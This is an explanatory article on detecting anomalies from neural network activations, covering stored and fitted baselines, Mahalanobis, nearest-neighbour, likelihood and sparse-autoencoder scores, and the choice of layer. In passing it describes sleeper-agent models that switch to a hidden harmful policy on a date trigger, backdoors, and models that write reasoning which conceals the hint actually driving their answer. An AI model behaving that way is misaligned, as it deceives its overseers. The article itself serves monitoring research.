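# Internal representations of normal behaviour in neural networks and their use in anomaly detection

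## What it means for a network to hold a baseline of normal

Anomaly detection means flagging unusual cases. A detector for a neural network can examine the network's inputs, its outputs, or its activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. Whichever it examines, the detector needs a baseline, a description of normal cases. Because the network has processed a very large number of ordinary examples during training, it may already contain such a description, which a detector could use instead of building its own.

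Activations matter here because they can reveal differences that do not show in the output. Suppose a language model gets a multiple-choice question with a hint that favours option B. The model picks B because of the hint, but writes a chain of reasoning that supports B without mentioning the hint. Anyone who reads only the answer and the reasoning sees nothing odd. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied cases of this kind, which they call motivated reasoning, and could identify them from the model's activations even when they were not easy to detect from the written reasoning.

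### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the result on. Each neuron in a layer computes one weighted sum of the inputs, usually followed by a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input. The neurons' outputs, called activations, are recomputed on each run. Any record of normal behaviour that lasts beyond one run must therefore be in the weights and biases, or in the calculation they jointly define.

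Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens next in a way that most later work has adopted. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer $\ell$ updates the stream $h$ in two steps:

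$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part moves information between tokens: it reads from the streams of some tokens and writes to the streams of others. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Each neuron in the MLP has one row of $W_1$, the pattern it responds to, and one column of $W_2$, the direction it adds to the stream when active. Elhage and colleagues say the stream is hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers wide, and a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns those scores into probabilities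 for the next token.

The equations leave out layer normalisation. Before an attention layer or MLP reads the stream, this step subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Researchers usually fold most of it into the neighbouring weights and treat the rest as a single rescaling factor.

### Stored, implicit and fitted baselines

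"Baseline" can mean three different things, and two toy devices keep them apart.

A thermostat can be built as a network with one neuron, which receives the room temperature $T$ in degrees Celsius and outputs heater power $\mathrm{ReLU}(20 - T)$. At 17 degrees the output is 3, and at 20 degrees or above it is zero. The neuron's bias, 20, encodes the temperature the room is supposed to have, and the network uses it on every input. This bias is a *stored baseline*, which is a quantity in a network's weights or circuits that encodes what is usual and that the network itself uses.

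A network that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit can have one hidden neuron, which computes $a = 1.8T$, and output $a + 32$. If it is used in a house where the temperature stays between 18 and 22 °C, $a$ stays between 32.4 and 39.6. That interval is an *implicit baseline*, meaning the region that activations occupy on normal inputs when nothing in the network compares new activations with it. The network's parameters, 1.8 and 32, contain no information about the house because they would be the same wherever it was used.

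An engineer then attaches a detector to the converter. For a month it logs $a$, finds a mean of 36, and from then on raises an alarm whenever $a$ lies more than 4 away from that mean. One day the kitchen catches fire, $T$ reaches 60, $a$ jumps to 108, and the alarm goes off. The logged mean is a *fitted baseline*, a description of normal activations that a detector records outside the network. The month of readings is the trusted set, meaning the examples on which the engineer takes the network's behaviour to be normal. The distance from 36 is an anomaly score, a number that rises as an example departs from the baseline. (Detectors for real networks measure distance across thousands of activations at once, with more elaborate formulas.)

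The detector works perfectly even though the converter has no record of what is normal. That record is in the detector and is lost when the detector is removed. A detector's success is therefore not evidence that the underlying network stores a baseline.

Conversely, a network can store a baseline while its activation is useless for catching a particular anomaly. Suppose a similar detector is attached to the thermostat's neuron, whose output in the same house ranges from 0 to 2. The detector misses the fire because the neuron's output is 0, the same as on any comfortable afternoon.

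If both devices are moved to a greenhouse kept at 30 degrees, the converter's activations cluster around 54, so its implicit baseline moves although no weight has changed. The thermostat's baseline stays at 20, which is wrong for the greenhouse. An implicit baseline cannot be wrong in this way, because it is wherever the normal activations fall. The thermostat's bias meets all three conditions that *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives for an internal state to count as a representation: the state carries information about something, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent.

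Some real networks store a simple baseline. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which at test time subtracts an average activation accumulated over the training data. Layer normalisation stores no such average, because it computes its mean and standard deviation from the current activation vector alone. Batch normalisation uses its stored average only to normalise activations. It is much harder to tell whether trained networks hold anything richer, closer to a record of which inputs or answers are usual.

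### Unusual inputs, unusual outputs and unusual behaviour

A network can have a baseline for its outputs without having one for its inputs, and vice versa. Suppose a classifier's training set had nine cat pictures for every dog picture. Its output biases will probably favour "cat" when a picture offers little evidence either way. These biases record the expected output, but not which pictures are usual. The language-model counterpart is a default guess based on the unigram distribution, which is how often each token occurs in a corpus regardless of context. Now suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, and its first step subtracts the average brightness of the training pictures. This network has a record of its expected input but no default answer.

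A rare input can still produce normal behaviour. For example, a network that learned to read handwritten letters may be given typed ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, class this as a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the correct labels do not. If the network reads the typed letters correctly, by the same steps as before, its behaviour is normal even though the input is out-of-distribution (unlike the training data).

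Abnormal behaviour on an ordinary input is the more worrying combination. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally when the year is 2023 and follows a hidden dangerous policy when the year is 2024. Because dates are common in prompts, a detector that looks for strange inputs is unlikely to flag this one. Detecting the hidden policy requires a baseline for how the network normally arrives at its outputs.

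A very unfamiliar input can still produce activations that look routine. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learned only to tell cars from trucks and then receives a picture of a dog. Its training did not require features that separate dogs from vehicles. If the features it did develop happen to match some features of the dog, it may confidently label the dog a truck. An implicit baseline can therefore only help determine whether activations are far from the usual ones, not whether the input is unfamiliar.

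### Reading activations and changing them

Anyone can read the 20 directly from the thermostat's bias. A language model has billions of unlabelled weights, so researchers have to infer what the weights encode. Some tools for doing this only read activations.

The simplest method is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from cases with and without some property, and trains a classifier of the form $w \cdot h + b$ to tell them apart. High accuracy on new cases shows that $h$ contains the information, but not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates this with models whose activations contained a linguistic property that they could not use for their task. Similarly, a probe on the converter's neuron can tell perfectly whether the room is warmer than 20 degrees by checking whether $a$ exceeds 36, but that threshold is in the probe, not in the network.

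A probe needs a property to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, directions in activation space that each stand for one property. The autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a long list of feature strengths $f$, nearly all of them zero:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

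The last term of the loss penalises active features. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the list of features is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation vector it reconstructs. Good reconstruction means the features are one workable description of the activations, but there may be others.

The logit lens decodes a middle layer as if it were the last, by applying $W_U$ to $h_\ell$ and seeing which tokens get the highest logits. This shows only roughly how a prediction builds up through the layers, because a middle layer may encode information in a format that $W_U$ was never trained to decode.

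Other tools change activations and watch what happens to the output. Ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the value it had in another run. To find where a model retrieves the city of the Space Needle, for example, a researcher can scramble the name in the prompt, so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle", and then restore activations from the intact run one at a time until "Seattle" comes back. Researchers can also turn a probe into an intervention, which is the idea behind *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They subtract from $h$ its component along the probe's direction $w$,

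$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Concept injection, which adds a vector for some concept to the residual stream during a run, belongs to the same family.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate what each kind of evidence can support. If a model's activations at some layer predict whether it will refuse a request, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. To say that the layer affects refusal, the researcher has to change the activations and see refusals change, and even then the claim covers only the conditions tested. Still stronger evidence is needed to say what would have happened on a particular prompt if an activation had been different.

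The three kinds of baseline therefore need different evidence. For an implicit baseline, it is enough to record activations on normal inputs and show that they stay within some region. A fitted baseline has to separate normal from anomalous examples that the detector has not seen before. A stored baseline requires an intervention, preferably one whose effect has a predicted direction. For example, changing the thermostat's 20 to 25 should make the heater come on at 23 degrees, where it previously stayed off. In a large network almost any damage changes something, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect with that of ablating random components of the same size. A null result is also weak evidence, because the network may hold the same information in a second place, in which case removing one copy changes nothing.

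### Measuring how well a detector works

A detector turns its anomaly score $s$ into a decision with a threshold $\lambda$, and raises an alarm when $s \ge \lambda$. Two rates describe the outcome. The true positive rate is the share of anomalies that set off the alarm. The false positive rate is the share of normal examples that do:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms} + \text{normal examples passed}}$$

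A lower threshold raises both rates. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under that curve is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example, and *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof of this. For example, if two anomalies score 9 and 4, and three normal examples score 1, 3 and 5, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

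AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are, so it can make a detector look much better than it is in practice. Suppose 100 of a million examples are anomalous, and a detector catches all 100 with a false positive rate of 1%. Its AUROC is at least 0.99, but it also raises 9,999 false alarms, so about 99 of every 100 alarms are mistakes.

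## Anomaly scores computed from activations, and the layers they are read from

The kitchen detector monitored a single neuron, and a month of readings was plenty to estimate the mean. A detector for a language model works the same way, but its inputs are vectors of several thousand numbers, one for every token at every layer, and there are often fewer trusted examples than a good fit requires.

### From a trusted set to an alarm

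Suppose a company wants to monitor a language model that answers customers' emails. Its engineers could build a detector in six steps:

1. They choose a trusted set, for example 3,000 past emails whose answers staff have checked.
2. They choose a layer and a token position, such as the residual stream after layer 16 at the last token of the email.
3. They run the model on every trusted email and record the activation vector $h$ at that place.
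4. They fit a description to 2,000 of these vectors. In the simplest case this is a mean and a spread.
5. They score each new email by how badly its activation fits the description.
6. They score the remaining 1,000 trusted emails, which played no part in the fit, and set the threshold from the result. If they tolerate a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest of these scores.

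None of the steps needs an example of an anomaly. This is the main attraction, because the most worrying anomalies are the ones nobody has seen yet. But the false alarm rate stays at 1% only while normal emails resemble the trusted ones. If the company starts selling in a new country, false alarms will probably rise even though the model is working correctly.

Researchers often tolerate a false positive rate far above 1%. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023), a study of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in text classifiers, states that the threshold is usually set to accept 95% of the training examples, which means a false positive rate of about 5%.

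Anomaly scores also depend on which token positions the activations are read from. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only the last token of the prompt, which can gather information from all the earlier ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for unsafe prompts, averages the activations of all tokens in the second-to-last layer. Averaging dilutes brief anomalies. If one token in 200 moves by 10 units, the average moves by 0.05. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a failure detector for robots that run on vision-language models, measures the distance separately at each token position and takes the largest. This worked better in its tests, perhaps because normal activations differ between positions. The largest of many distances is high even for a normal input, so the threshold has to be set from the largest distances of normal inputs.

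### Distance from the trusted mean

The kitchen detector measured plain distance from the mean. In many dimensions that works badly, because activations spread much further in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance takes the spread into account:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the trusted activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which has each coordinate's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere.

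For example, suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with mean $(0,0)$ and variances 4 and 0.25. The formula becomes $D = \sqrt{x^2/4 + y^2/0.25}$. The point $(3,0)$ has distance $\sqrt{9/4} = 1.5$, and the point $(0,1.5)$ has distance $\sqrt{2.25/0.25} = 3$. The second point is more anomalous, even though its Euclidean distance from the mean is half as large, because trusted activations typically vary by about 2 units along the first axis and only half a unit along the second.

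Directions with little normal variation may be exactly where a detector should look. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* reports that inputs which make a language model misbehave cause their most telling shifts there. Its detector looks at how much each layer changes the residual stream, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, and divides each coordinate's deviation by that coordinate's standard deviation:

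$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert_2$$

This is Mahalanobis distance with all correlations set to zero.

Mahalanobis distance works well when normal activations form a single, roughly ellipsoidal cloud, as data from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution would, but it can fail badly when they don't. Suppose half the trusted emails are complaints and half are orders, and their activations form tight clusters at $(-5,0)$ and $(5,0)$. The mean is $(0,0)$, where no trusted email lands. An anomaly that lands there has distance zero, which is the most normal score possible.

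The standard fix is to give each known class its own mean and score each input by its distance to the nearest one. *AdaptiveGuard* does this with one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, and flags anything far from both as unfamiliar. If the classes are unlabelled, a mixture of Gaussians can find clusters in the data. *Trust The Typical* (2026) fits such a mixture to safe prompts alone, but it represents each prompt by a few statistics about its position among reference prompts instead of raw activations.

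Another variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, compares the trusted set with a broad background sample. It fits a second Gaussian to the background and subtracts the squared distance $D_0^2$ measured with that:

$$D_{\mathrm{rel}}(h) = D(h)^2 - D_0(h)^2$$

The aim is to cancel directions in which the trusted set is no more regular than other data. In the two-coordinate example, let the background also have mean $(0,0)$, with variances 16 and 0.25. The point $(3,0)$ now scores $2.25 - 0.56 = 1.69$ and $(0,1.5)$ scores $9 - 9 = 0$, which reverses their ranking. This helps if deviations along the second axis are noise, but if the anomalies lie along that axis, the detector will miss them. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a simplified relative distance in preliminary experiments, found it worse than the plain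 one and dropped it.

### When there are fewer examples than dimensions

The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so its covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A trusted set of 500 emails is too small to estimate them. Once their mean is subtracted, 500 vectors span at most 499 directions. In the remaining 3,597 or more, the estimated variance is exactly zero, and Mahalanobis distance would require dividing by it. Having slightly more examples than dimensions doesn't solve the problem, because the smallest variances are still greatly underestimated, so harmless new emails get very large distances.

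The same shortage ruins the threshold if the engineers skip step 6 and reuse the examples from the fit. Suppose they have $n$ examples, with $n - 1$ no larger than the number of dimensions, and measure distance only in the directions where these examples vary. Unless some of the examples are redundant, every one of them then has exactly the same distance:

$$D = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For 100 examples this is 9.9. Each example has added its own direction to the estimated spread, so none looks more typical than another.

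One remedy is to keep fewer directions. *TrajGuard* (2026), which detects jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), first projects activations onto their principal components, the directions of greatest variation. This projection discards any part of an anomaly that lies outside those directions. In the two-coordinate example, keeping only the first axis moves $(0,1.5)$ onto the mean.

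*TrajGuard* also uses shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance $S$ with a simple matrix that has no zero variances. A common form is

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)S + \lambda\,\bar v\,I$$

where $\bar v$ is the average variance, $I$ the identity matrix and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1. Every direction now has some variance to divide by. The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates a good $\lambda$ from the data.

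Setting all correlations to zero, as *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* does within each layer, leaves only 4,096 variances to estimate. But the detector then ignores how coordinates vary together, so if two of them normally rise and fall together, an input on which one rises and the other falls may get an ordinary score.

In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023) avoid the covariance matrix, partly because it is often numerically unstable for network activations. They multiply the length of each activation by the cosine of its angle to each class mean, then average the results, weighted by the classifier's predicted probabilities.

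### Distance to stored examples

Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of the cloud. The detector keeps the trusted activations and measures how far a new one is from the $K$ closest. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the average distance:

$$s_{\mathrm{KNN}}(h) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert h - h_i\rVert_2$$

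Another version takes the highest cosine similarity between $h$ and any stored activation, and reverses the sign so that unusual activations score high.

With two tight clusters, an anomaly halfway between them now gets a high score. With thousands of trusted points from the two-coordinate example, the score would rank $(0,1.5)$ above $(3,0)$ without a covariance matrix, because many more trusted points lie near $(3,0)$. The score relies on new normal examples landing close to old ones. In thousands of dimensions they may not, unless the trusted set is very large, because random points in such spaces tend to be almost equally far apart. Nearest-neighbour scores are also sensitive to mistakes in the trusted set. If $K$ is 1 and the set contains one anomaly, every later copy of that anomaly scores close to zero.

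The right distance can differ from place to place. Suppose routine password requests produce activations about 0.1 apart, while complaints, which are more varied, lie about 2 apart. A new activation one unit from its neighbours would be very odd among the password requests and ordinary among the complaints, but its nearest-neighbour score is 1 in both places. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing densities:

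$$\mathrm{LOF}(h) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\rho(h_i)}{\rho(h)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the local density, roughly one divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbours. The new activation scores about 10 among the password requests and no more than 1 among the complaints. Near-duplicates can distort the score. If the trusted set contains twenty copies of a form letter, the density around them is so high that a slightly reworded copy looks like an extreme outlier.

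The choice between these scores may matter less in practice than one would expect from their formulas. Johnston and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis detector and a local-outlier-factor detector on deliberately faulty language models and found that their results correlated at 0.97.

### PatchCore, and what its anomaly signal contains

PatchCore, a 2022 detector for inspecting manufactured goods, applies nearest-neighbour scoring to image patches. A pretrained image network with fixed weights turns each patch into a vector called an embedding. PatchCore keeps a representative subset of the embeddings from pictures of flawless products in a memory bank. For each patch embedding $z_p$ in a new picture, it finds the closest stored embedding $m_p$ and uses the distance $\lVert z_p - m_p\rVert_2$ as the patch's anomaly score. It then combines the patch scores into one score for the whole picture.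 The patch scores also show where the fault is.

A scratch on a metal part moves an embedding away from its nearest normal neighbour, but so does a reflection. Distance alone cannot distinguish them, but the direction of the move might. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, therefore study the whole difference vector between the two embeddings, or residual, $r_p = z_p - m_p$. For each type of product, they train a small sparse autoencoder with 64 features, which reconstructs each residual from at most four of them. They then give GPT-5.6 Sol example patches for each feature, and it describes what the patches have in common and labels the feature "anomaly", "distractor" or "uncertain".

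De Santis and colleagues use the labels to edit the signal. They set the distractor features to zero, multiply the anomaly features by a factor between 1 and 5, add the edited residual back to $m_p$, and score the result with PatchCore as usual. They keep the part of the residual that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that unknown kinds of fault still have some chance of being detected.

On average, GPT-5.6 Sol labelled about 41 of the 64 features found in the deviations from normal as distractors, meaning harmless variation, and 22 as anomalies. In one picture of a fault-free drinks can, removing one feature for glare lowered the anomaly score by 29%. In a picture of bagged goods with a fault, removing a feature for upside-down labels lowered the score by 42%.

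| Average AUROC | 40 product types | Same, with added blur, noise and similar | 3 RobustAD types | Same, photographed under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PatchCore | 0.872 | 0.807 | 0.875 | 0.607 |
| Edited, features labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.886 | 0.821 | 0.906 | 0.660 |
| Edited, features labelled by how well each separates known faults | 0.881 | 0.819 | 0.891 | 0.564 |

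The gains on the 40 product types are small but seem to depend on the labels, because random labels lowered AUROC to 0.855. The evidence is mixed on RobustAD, a benchmark with real changes in lighting, pose and background. On its original photographs, random labels also raised AUROC, to 0.891, which is about half of the improvement from the model's labels. Under changed conditions, the model's labels improved the detector, random labels gave no gain, and labels based on known faults made it worse than before. The RobustAD results are not very secure because they cover only three product types.

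The method also needs faulty examples, and PatchCore has the large advantage of not needing them. Both the autoencoder and the amplification factor come from a calibration set that is half anomalies, although these sets are tiny, with a median of 20 pictures across the 40 product types.

### Likelihood under a model of the activations

Instead of storing the trusted activations, a detector can learn their probability distribution and flag whatever is improbable. A normalising flow does this with an invertible network $f$, which training shapes so that it turns normal activations into samples from a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a standard Gaussian. *BUSSARD* (2026), which looks for unusual relationships between objects in a scene, trains its flow on normal data alone and uses the negative log-likelihood as the anomaly score:

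$$s(h) = -\log p(h) = -\log p_z(f(h)) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|$$

The determinant corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $h$. In the two-coordinate example, $f(x,y) = (x/2,\,2y)$ turns the activations into a standard Gaussian. Its determinant is 1, so the score is $D^2/2 + \log 2\pi$, which gives 2.96 for $(3,0)$ and 6.34 for $(0,1.5)$. For Gaussian data, likelihood and Mahalanobis distance therefore rank points the same way. A flow has the advantage that it can also learn curved shapes.

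Its best-known fault is that it sometimes gives anomalies a higher likelihood than normal data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats this fault as rare in tabular data. That offers only limited reassurance about activations, because most tables have far fewer columns than an activation has entries.

Part of the explanation lies in high-dimensional geometry. In a standard Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet practically every sample lies about 64 units away from it. An activation at the exact centre would have a log-likelihood 2,048 higher than the average normal one, even though nothing normal ever lands there. A typicality score handles this by asking whether the likelihood is unusual in either direction:

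$$s_{\mathrm{typ}}(h) = \left| -\log p(h) - H \right|$$

$H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over normal data. According to *LACToS* (2026), earlier studies found that typicality detects unfamiliar images better than likelihood does, especially in high dimensions.

A detector that flags only large Mahalanobis distances also misses activations that are unusually close to the mean. With 4,096 Gaussian dimensions, the squared distance of a normal activation averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A value of 3,000 is about 12 standard deviations below average, but the detector would not flag it. This matters because unfamiliar inputs can produce smaller activations than usual.

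Newer density models use diffusion. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, collected a billion activations from a middle layer of Llama models as they processed web text. They mixed each activation $h$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in proportion $t$, giving $h_t = (1-t)h + t\epsilon$, and trained a second network $u_\theta$ to predict $\epsilon - h$ from the mixture. To do this well, the network has to learn what real activations look like. Its average error on one activation could then serve as an anomaly score:

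$$s(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\lVert u_\theta(h_t, t) - (\epsilon - h)\rVert^2$$

Luo and colleagues suggest this use only as future work. They tested how realistic the learned distribution is by generating 50,000 activations from noise and comparing them with real ones by Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two sets are in mean and covariance. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the distance was 0.53 for their largest model, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations and 1.99 for sparse-autoencoder reconstructions of real activations. The model did less well on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where the distance was 5.93, compared with 2.60 for real activations and 6.91 for the autoencoder. Such models also take a lot of compute. The best one for the smaller Llama has 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the network whose activations it describes.

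*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained the same kind of model on activations from ESM-2, a network for protein sequences, then pushed real activations step by step in a direction associated with hydrophobic proteins, keeping the activations' length constant. The error rose at every step, from 0.869 to 1.743, so it can be used to detect activations that the network would not normally produce, at least when a researcher has displaced them on purpose. Neither team tested whether it detects natural anomalies.

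Even normal activations have some error, because noise and signal in a mixture can't be fully separated. In *Flow Mismatching*, Chen, Moradi and Paynabar (2026) used a closely related score on images and showed mathematically that it splits into an unavoidable part and a part that grows with the difference between the test image and the normal distribution. Only the second part helps with detection. To keep the randomness of $\epsilon$ and $t$ from obscuring it, they combine the mismatch over many noise samples.

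All of these models measure whether an activation would be unusual for any text, which is a weak test because it can miss text that is unusual only in its context. An angry reply to a polite email, for example, may produce common activations because angry text is common. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained models to predict a language model's average activation over its answer from its activations on the prompt, before it starts answering. They used 500,000 prompts with four sampled answers each, and their probabilistic versions predict a distribution of likely answers.

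He and Jiralerspong did not test the forecasts for anomaly detection, but a detector could score an answer by how far its activation lies from the forecast. The forecast distributions would first need to be narrowed, because they had about 1.3 to 1.5 times the true variance on ordinary chats and nearly twice the true variance on a collection of prompts that elicit strange behaviour. A detector built on them as they are would flag too few anomalies. *UniSteer* (2026) also makes the baseline conditional, in this case on a written description. Its model learns which activations go with a description, and it classifies a new activation by finding the description that lets the model reconstruct it best.

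### Scores from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder already splits an activation into named parts, so a detector can look for parts that never occurred before. Johnston and colleagues count the features that are active on the new example but were never active on the trusted set:

$$s(x) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\left[f_j(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ f_j(x') = 0 \text{ for every trusted } x'\right]$$

A major advantage of this score is that a person can inspect the result. If an alarm goes off and the new features concern bank transfers, for example, engineers know where to start investigating.

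Scoring an input by its new features assumes that nearly every normal feature has already been active somewhere in the trusted set, which takes a lot of data. A feature that is active on one normal example in 10,000 has a 90% chance of never appearing among 1,000 trusted ones. A dictionary with tens of thousands of features may contain many of these, and each will count as new when it first appears. The method also misses anomalies that combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way, because they score zero. Johnston and colleagues also tried Mahalanobis distance on the features, treating them as independent. This accounts for how strongly each feature is active, but it also misses new combinations.

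A second score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$. An autoencoder learns to rebuild what it has often seen, so a large error suggests something new. This works best when the autoencoder is trained on the trusted set alone. One trained on broad web text may rebuild an anomaly well, because the anomaly is abnormal only for this particular use of the model. Normal activations also have sizeable errors, and an anomaly's error has to be distinguishable from these. When Luo and colleagues replaced the activations of Llama 8B with an autoencoder's reconstructions of ordinary web text, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.20, four times as much as with their diffusion model.

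### Which layer to use

All of these scores can be computed at any layer, and the choice often matters more than the formula. Guglielmo and Masana measured how much there is to gain. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and an energy score that people normally apply to the final logits. They applied it to the activations $a_\ell$ of every layer:

$$E_\ell(x) = -\log\sum_i e^{a_\ell^i(x)}$$

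They then asked how well the best hidden layer would do if it were picked by an oracle, someone who already knows which pictures are anomalies.

| AUROC on CIFAR-10 | New classes, similar pictures | New classes, very different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Final logits | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Best hidden layer, picked by the oracle | 0.903 | 0.960 |
| All layers combined by nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.890 |
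| All layers combined by Mahalanobis distance | 0.665 | 0.876 |

The hidden layers clearly contain useful information, but the three methods that combined all layers without an oracle (the table lists two) all did worse on average than the logits alone. The oracle also had an extra advantage, because anomalies had lower energy than normal pictures in some layers, rather than higher, and Guglielmo and Masana counted whichever direction worked. Even so, the best hidden layer did not always beat the logits. With a vision transformer and similar pictures, it reached only 0.794, compared with 0.909 for the logits.

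In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of vision network and found instead that the final layer was usually the best one to use alone. Part of the disagreement probably comes from their passing every layer's activations through the network's final classification or projection step. That step was built for the last layer, so the method has the same weakness as the logit lens.

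Combining a few layers did improve detection in this study. The best results came from three to six layers, always including the last. The main test used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and a threshold that accepts 95% of normal pictures. On average, 42.3% of unfamiliar pictures were wrongly accepted as normal with the last layer alone, compared with 30.7% with selected layers. For pictures of textures the share fell from 57% to 26%, but for one collection of scenes it rose from 37% to 46%. Combining layers gave almost no improvement with a larger version of CLIP.

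For text classifiers, *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation* found that the last layer is rarely the best and that an oracle choosing the layer could do far better. Its method computes a score for every layer and class, compares the pattern across layers with those of the training examples, and takes the smallest result over the classes. Across four models and more than 186 pairs of normal and unfamiliar datasets, this came close to the oracle without using any anomalies. The CIFAR-10 result was much less encouraging, possibly because Guglielmo and Masana reduced each layer to a single energy value before comparing anything. How the layers are combined also seems to matter. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) got its best Mahalanobis results from the last layer alone, and suggests that a Gaussian may be too crude a description when several layers are combined.

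### Why no single layer is best

Different anomalies show up at different depths because layers respond to different features. In an image network, early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to objects. When Guglielmo and Masana added fog to CIFAR-10 pictures, scores from the final logits gave an AUROC of 0.71, while the best hidden layer reached 0.97. With random noise, the figures were 0.84 and close to 1. Early layers did well on these corruptions, and later ones on new classes. The logits' weaker result on fog makes sense because a good classifier learns to ignore fog, so much of the evidence of it is gone by the last layer.

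In a language model, gibberish might look strange from the first layers, but an ordinary email that triggers a hidden bad policy should look normal until the layer where the model starts processing it differently from other emails. That depth varies between models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* studied backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model to harmful behaviour, and found the strongest signal in the middle layers of Llama 3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma 2.

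Picking the layer that best detects a set of known anomalies makes results look better than they are.

The first is luck. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each with a true AUROC of 0.60, and each is tested on the same 50 anomalies and 50 normal examples. Each measured AUROC would have a typical error of about 0.06. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring layer would score about 0.72 on average, despite being no better than the rest. Errors in neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. Testing the chosen layers on fresh data solves this problem. *TrajGuard*, for instance, chooses its eight layers using jailbreaks that share no prompts or templates with those in its final test.

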